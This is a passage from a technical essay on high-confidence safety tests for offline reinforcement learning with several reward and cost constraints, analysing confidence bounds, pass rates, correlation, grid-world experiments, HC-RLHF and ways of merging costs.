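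The main difficulty is the size of ε. Survival counts as 100 and death as −100, so two policies can differ by at most 200 points. When the user cared only about survival, the reported policy had an estimated gain of 1.3 points over the clinicians, but its ε was 0.01, for which the proposition allows a loss of 100 points. For two of the other three weightings, the reported results match those for ε = 10, where the allowed loss is 100,000 points.

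The log is also too small for the transition set to be informative. With 752 states, a state-action pair needs 266 visits before its error term falls below 2, the largest possible difference between two distributions. The clinicians' most common action in each state averaged only 138 visits. The error terms can still serve as a rough penalty on rare actions, but they cannot certify anything.

The reported safety depended heavily on the choice of ε. With all the weight on survival, the policy with ε = 0.01 had a lower estimated penalty for rare treatments than the clinicians. At ε = 0.1, one of the two estimators gave a penalty of 13.8, above the clinicians' 13.6, and at ε = 0.5 the other gave 16.2. Choosing ε on validation data would not by itself invalidate a model-based guarantee, since the confidence set covers the policies for every ε. But here the reported policies stayed within the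 constraints because ε was chosen using validation estimates, not because of the proposition.

The uncertainty limit probably also contributed little to the drop in vasopressor recommendations described in the first section. The two policies that recommend vasopressors less often have nearly the same estimated returns as policies trained with no limit on ε. The penalty for rare treatments is the more likely cause.

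A proper test would fix δ and ε in advance, draw many datasets from a known environment and count how often the loss exceeds the stated bound. The bound would also have to be small enough that the loss could exceed it. Hospital records cannot be used for this test because the true returns of the new policies are unknown.

### Bands for the distribution of returns

A confidence set can also cover many quantities without a model of the environment. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution of a candidate's return G, which shows how often episodes go badly as well as how they go on average. Let F(g) be the probability that G is at most g. Their method has four steps:

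1. Choose several key points, which are possible values of the return.
2. At each key point g, estimate F(g) by averaging the importance weights of the episodes with returns of at most g, counting the others as zero. Compute a confidence interval around it, using levels that sum to δ.
3. Extend the intervals to a band over all values. F never decreases, so a lower bound at one point also holds at every higher point, and an upper bound also holds at every lower point.
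4. For each statistic of interest, find its smallest and largest values among the distributions inside the band.

The union bound applies to the key points, so it does not depend on how many statistics are computed. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the upper bounds on F at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The worst distribution that these bounds allow gives probability 0.10 to a return of 0, 0.20 to 0.25, 0.30 to 0.5 and 0.40 to 0.75. Its mean is 0.50, its median is 0.5 and the average of its worst fifth is 0.125. These are lower bounds on the candidate's true mean, median and tail average, and they all hold whenever the three bounds on F hold.

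Chandak and colleagues compared the band with separate bounds in several simulators, including one for diabetes treatment. They bounded four statistics with a total δ of 0.05, so each separate bound was allowed a failure probability of 0.05/4. The band's bounds on the mean were competitive with a method designed for the mean, and its bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data that separate variance bounds did. Bounds on statistics that depend heavily on the tails, such as the variance and the average of the worst episodes, needed more data than bounds on the median. Bootstrap intervals were much narrower, but they have no finite-sample guarantee, and the operator must still divide δ among the statistics.

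*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) takes a similar approach to problems with a single decision. If the estimate of F is within h of the truth everywhere, the error of any Lipschitz statistic is at most h times a constant that depends on the statistic. For returns between 0 and 1, the constant is 1 for the mean and 10 for the average of the worst tenth. A band with h = 0.03 therefore gives the mean to within 0.03 but the tail average only to within 0.3. The median has no such constant, because a small error in F can change the median a lot when few returns lie near it. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends these simultaneous bounds to sequences of decisions, using a doubly robust estimate of F.

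One band does not cover several costs, because the distribution of one return does not determine the distribution of another. Two treatment policies may have identical distributions of survival but very different rates of low blood sugar. A transition model can cover both outcomes because the same sequence of states and actions produces them. A band also covers only one policy, since another policy would change the importance weights.

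An operator with one reward and four costs therefore needs five bands and has to divide δ among them. With 20 key points per band, there are 100 one-sided bounds, and ln(100/0.05) is 7.6. A band for the joint distribution of all five returns would cover every cost at once, but a grid with 20 points in each direction has 3.2 million points, which raises the logarithm to 18.0. This increase is worthwhile only if the operator needs a claim about outcomes that occur together, such as the probability that the same patient has both a poor recovery and a dangerous drop in blood sugar.

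## How often a policy passes as constraints are added

Leaving δ undivided keeps the bounds narrow, but a good policy must still pass every test. If it passes each of five independent tests with probability 0.90, it passes all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. With 17 such tests, the probability is 0.17.

In the running example, a claim passes with probability 0.90 at the 0.05 level if its true margin is 0.093, or 2.93 standard errors. Every claim in the table has this margin, and the table separates the effect of adding tests from the effect of splitting δ. The last two columns show how many safety episodes would restore a 90% chance of release.

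| Claims | Pass rate, each at δ | Pass rate, equal split | Episodes for 90%, each at δ | Episodes for 90%, equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1,580 | 2,220 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.00007 | 2,010 | 3,230 |

For five claims under the equal split, the operator needs 1,220 extra episodes, about 580 because there are more tests and 640 because the bounds are wider. The all-pass rule avoids only the 640 episodes due to wider bounds.

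Clinical trials face the same two problems. According to *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*, detecting a medium-sized effect on one outcome with 80% power takes 64 participants per group. If success on either of two outcomes is enough, the trial must lower the significance level of each test and needs 78 per group. If the drug must succeed on both, each test keeps its original level, but the trial needs 83 per group. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* notes that such an increase in sample size may be impossible for rare diseases.

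How often a policy passes depends more on how many claims are doubtful than on how many there are in total. For example, if one margin is 0.093 and the other four are 0.12, the candidate passes all five tests with probability 0.84.

### The effect of correlation

Positive correlation makes a policy more likely to pass every test, because the tests then tend to fail on the same datasets. In the next table, each claim again has a 90% chance of passing on its own, δ is undivided, and every pair of estimates has the same correlation.

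| Correlation | Pass rate, 5 claims | Pass rate, 17 claims | Extra data for 90%, 5 claims | Extra data for 90%, 17 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 58% | 101% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 48% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 24% | 39% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.5 triples the pass rate for 17 claims but cuts the data needed for a 90% pass rate by only 9%. To reach 90% overall, each test must fail on few datasets, and at moderate correlations such rare failures seldom coincide. *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials* (Huang, Hung and colleagues, 2017) reports a similarly small reduction. In a trial that needs 90% power to succeed on both of two outcomes, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the sample size from 117 to 111 per group. The weaker outcome alone would need about 104 per group.

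Negative correlation between the estimates can lower the pass rate by only a limited amount. If five tests each fail 10% of the time, then by the union bound at least one fails on at most half of the datasets, so the pass rate is at least 0.50. If every pair of the five estimates has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −0.25, where the pass rate is 0.54.

The correlations from shared importance weights fall between these cases. In the earlier example, the correlation was about 0.85 between costs and −0.86 between each cost and the reward. With these values, a candidate with one reward claim and four cost claims passes with probability 0.72. If the operator applies the importance weights to each cost's distance from its maximum, instead of to the cost itself, all the correlations become positive. The probability of passing then rises to 0.81, provided the standard errors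 do not grow.

### The grid-world experiments

Satija and colleagues tested their two methods in simulated environments, where they could calculate each policy's true returns. An agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Each cell is a pit with probability 0.3, and each move may fail and leave the agent where it is. One reward signal favours reaching the goal quickly, and the other subtracts a point for every action taken in a pit. The baseline mixes a policy that moves at random with the best policy that respects a limit on pits.

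The main experiment tested twelve combinations of baseline quality and user preferences in each of 100 random environments. δ was set to 0.1, and a new policy counted as a failure if it did worse than the baseline on either signal. Multi-objective HCPI, the importance-weighted method, and multi-objective SPIBB, the model-based method, both kept their average failure rates below 0.1 at every sample size. The average improvement of both methods grew with the amount of data.

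Two simpler methods did worse. Maximising the weighted sum of the rewards failed often at every sample size. Adding the advantage constraints, which forbid an estimated loss on either signal in any state, helped with large datasets but not with small ones, where the estimates were unreliable. With the same data, the tuned model-based method improved on the baseline by more than the importance-weighted method did. The tuning used one environment with known returns, which an operator would not have.

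These results do not show how often either method released a new policy. The average improvement counts a run as zero when it keeps the baseline, so a gain of 10 on half the runs gives the same average as a gain of 5 on all of them. Thomas and colleagues reported the two quantities separately for their simulated diabetes treatment. With a single constraint on low blood sugar, their algorithm never returned a harmful policy in 200 trials and could improve the treatment with three to six months of daily records.

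The second grid-world experiment added more kinds of pit, each with its own reward signal. The user cared only about reaching the goal, but the new policy still had to match the baseline on every kind of pit. With up to 17 objectives (one goal and sixteen kinds of pit), the earlier trends held. For some setting of its budget ε, the model-based method improved the policy more, with a failure rate below 0.1. Beyond 17, Satija and colleagues found no clear trends. Both methods became very conservative, and keeping the baseline was usually the best choice. The averages cover 100 runs but only ten random environments, so the exact number of objectives at which the methods stalled is uncertain.

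### Why both methods stalled

Wider bounds can explain only part of this result. Multi-objective HCPI tests each signal at δ/d, so its critical value rises from 1.645 with two objectives to 2.52 with 17. Its candidate policies must also pass more tests. Multi-objective SPIBB has no final safety test, and its error term hardly depends on the number of objectives.

The advantage constraints are a more likely common cause. The model-based method imposes one per objective in each state, which makes 1,700 for 17 objectives and 100 states. The importance-weighted method is also subject to them, because Satija and colleagues trained its learned policy using an optimiser with the same constraints, then mixed that policy with the baseline. If the constraints leave little room for change, both methods stay close to the baseline even before any safety test.

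A geometric calculation shows how quickly that room can disappear. With four actions whose probabilities sum to 1, the agent can change its policy in a state along three independent dimensions. Each advantage constraint rules out half of the possible directions of change. If the constraints pointed in random directions, Wendel's theorem gives the probability that some direction satisfies all d of them:

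[1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)(d − 2)/2] / 2^(d−1).

This probability is 1 for up to three objectives, 0.69 for five and 0.002 for 17. Advantages in a real environment are not random, since a more direct route to the goal may also avoid several kinds of pit. The advantages in the experiment must have been better aligned than random ones, because both methods still worked with 17 objectives.

More data would not remove this obstacle if the true advantages conflict. The constraints also exclude some good policies. A policy that enters one extra pit early and avoids three later may beat the baseline overall, but it violates the advantage constraint in the first state.

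The environments may also have contributed. Adding more kinds of pit made the task harder, and Satija and colleagues relaxed the pit limit from 2 to 10 when constructing the best policy. Some environments may have had few policies that beat the baseline on every objective. An experimenter could check this directly because the true environments were known, and could also record how often the learned policy differed from the baseline and how often it passed the safety test. Adding identical copies of one pit signal would isolate the effect of dividing δ. The copies would leave the advantage constraints unchanged and their tests would always agree, so only the bounds would widen.

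### The share of bad policies among those released

A low pass rate can also raise the share of released policies that are bad. Suppose half of all candidates are bad and pass with probability 0.05, the most that the release guarantee allows. If good candidates pass with probability 0.59, the bad share of releases is

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.08.

If good candidates pass with probability 0.17, the share of released policies that are bad rises to 0.23. The guarantee holds in both cases because it limits the share of datasets that lead to a bad release.

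This increase depends on which bad candidates the algorithm proposes. A bad candidate passes 5% of the time only if one margin is just below zero and the others are very wide. If its other margins match a good candidate's, each extra test reduces both pass rates by the same factor, so the bad share stays at 5.3% for any number of independent claims.

Splitting δ does not necessarily make releases more trustworthy. With 17 claims at the margins in the first table, a good candidate passes under the equal split on 0.007% of datasets, while a bad candidate with one margin just below zero and sixteen very wide ones passes on 0.3%. If good and bad candidates of these kinds are equally common, about 98% of releases are bad, although releases of any kind are very rare. Before using the safety data, an operator should therefore estimate how often a plausible good candidate would pass, and collect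 more episodes if that rate is very low.

### Learning a candidate that can pass

The learning step can improve the pass rate by looking for policies with margins wide enough for the later test. A candidate whose true margin equals the amount the test subtracts passes only half the time. If the margin is twice that amount, it passes a single test at level δ with probability 1 − δ under the normal approximation.

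The more independent claims a policy must pass, the larger its margins must be relative to the subtracted amount. At δ = 0.05, a 90% chance of passing requires margins of 1.78 times the subtracted amount for one claim, 2.24 times for five and 2.52 times for 17. The algorithm should aim for even larger margins on the learning data, because a policy that looks good on that data will usually have smaller true margins.

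*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies this idea to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness on people's comparisons of responses. It then trains the language model to maximise reward while keeping

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost

within the limit. With a batch of B responses during training and n_s samples in the safety test,

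K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_s/√n_s,

where t_B and t_s are the Student critical values for the two sample sizes. The second term is twice the amount that the safety test will subtract. The first allows for noise in the training batches and for overfitting as the optimiser compares many possible models.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the safety test and none was unsafe. If the true pass rate were 90%, 30 passes in a row would occur only 4% of the time, so the rate was probably higher. However, the trials resampled their data from a common source, so they were not fully independent. A separate experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, which has no statistical safety test, using one training run at each of five cost limits. Both methods produced safe models at the three loosest limits, but only HC-RLHF did so at the two strictest.

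This setting is easier than most offline policy improvement because HC-RLHF can generate new responses from the candidate and score them with the cost model, so it needs no importance weights. Its certificate covers only the cost model's average score, which may differ from the harm people would perceive.

The experiment also certifies only one cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) likewise describes Safe RLHF as having one reward and one cost, and lists HC-RLHF among its successors. The text-message experiment by Cho and colleagues certifies two outcomes and reports how often each method returns a new policy. Some of its candidate policies had margins of only about 0.008 standard errors. With a margin that small, a single test at level 0.1 would pass a true claim only about 10% of the time. The grid-world scaling experiment therefore remains more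 informative about large numbers of objectives, although it covers few environments.

Aiming for wider margins usually reduces reward somewhat, and it fails if no policy is far enough inside every limit. The importance-weighted method in the grid world does not aim for wider margins when it learns its initial policy, because the advantage constraints allow estimated margins of zero. It relies on mixing that policy with the baseline to find a policy that passes.

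### Moving data to the safety test

Moving episodes from learning to the safety test narrows every bound. In the running example, increasing the safety episodes from 1,000 to 1,200 would raise the pass rate for five independent claims from 0.59 to 0.74, if the candidate stayed the same. But only 50 episodes would remain for learning. A margin averaged over those 50 episodes has a standard error of 0.14, larger than the true margin of 0.093, so the algorithm could easily choose a worse candidate. Even using all 1,250 episodes for the test would raise the pass rate to only 0.77.

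Moving samples from training to the safety test helps more when the training set is much larger than the test set. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* used 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test in its experiment with different cost limits. Moving 4,000 of the training samples to the test would narrow the test's bound by 29% and shrink the training set by less than 6%. The operator must choose the split before using the safety data.

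### Dropping redundant constraints

An operator can omit the test for one constraint if meeting another constraint guarantees that it is met. Suppose one cost counts days on which blood sugar falls below 70 mg/dL and another counts days on which it falls below 54. Every day in the second group is also in the first, so if both costs have the same limit, a policy that meets it for the first cost also meets it for the second. Usually the limit for the more dangerous event is stricter, and then both tests are necessary.

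Two costs may rise and fall together while only one exceeds its limit, so high correlation alone does not make a claim redundant. Under the all-pass rule, dropping one of two perfectly correlated claims with equal margins does not make the policy more likely to pass, since the two claims pass or fail together. Dropping one does help when δ is divided among the claims, because each remaining claim gets a larger share. The operator must drop claims before seeing the safety results, because removing a test after it fails would invalidate the release guarantee.

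### Merging costs

Merging several outcomes into one measure leaves only one test to pass. *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* compares this approach with separate tests in simulated trials where two outcomes have a correlation of 0.4. When each separate test had 72% power, both succeeded in 56% of trials, while a global test of the combined effect succeeded in 85%. When the separate tests had 87% and 51% power, both succeeded in 47% of trials, and the global test again succeeded in 85%. The global test succeeds more often partly because passing it, as with other combined measures, shows less than passing separate tests.

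In an appendix, Satija and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of rewards has the same weakness. With two objectives and positive weights λ₀ and λ₁, a merged constraint requires only that

λ₀[J₀(π) − J₀(π_b)] + λ₁[J₁(π) − J₁(π_b)] ≥ 0.

The second difference can be negative if the first is large enough, as in the sepsis results. The policy that maximised survival alone had an estimated survival return of 97.7, compared with 64.8 for the clinicians, but its penalty for rare treatments was 27.6 instead of 13.6. With equal weights, its total is 70.0 and the clinicians' is 51.2, so it would satisfy the merged constraint despite doubling the penalty.

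More data cannot correct this, because a policy can satisfy the merged claim while breaking one of the original limits. Suppose four margins in the running example are 0.12 and the fifth is −0.10. Their average is 0.076, and if the estimates are independent, the policy passes a test of that average on more than 99.9% of datasets.

Limiting the sum of the costs can enforce each individual limit if no cost is negative and the limit on the sum is strict enough. If four costs each have a limit of 0.10, keeping their total below 0.10 ensures that all four limits hold. However, a policy with an expected cost of 0.04 on each meets all four limits but fails the limit on the sum, because its total is 0.16.

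Another option is to record, for each episode, the largest amount by which any cost exceeds its limit. If the expected value of this largest excess is at most zero, every expected cost is within its limit. One test therefore covers all the costs, but it can reject policies that are well within every limit. Suppose four independent harms each occur in 5% of episodes and each has a limit of 10%. At least one occurs in 18.5% of episodes, so the expected largest excess is 0.185 × 0.9 − 0.815 × 0.1 = 0.085. This is above zero, so the policy fails even though each harm occurs at half the permitted rate.

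Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use a smooth version of the maximum. They first replace every satisfied constraint's value with zero, so room under one limit cannot compensate for a violation of another. For m constraints with violations v₁, …, v_m, their combined measure in a given state is

H = (1/θ) ln[ (1 + e^(θv₁) + … + e^(θv_m)) / (m + 1) ],

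where θ is a positive constant. H is zero only if every violation is zero, and it approaches the largest violation as θ grows. Their algorithm learns by acting in simulated environments and provides no statistical certificate from a fixed log. An operator could calculate H from logged episodes and bound its expected value, but requiring that value to be zero would forbid every violation. That is far stricter than a limit on average cost, and a finite log can't certify it by placing a positive upper bound on H.
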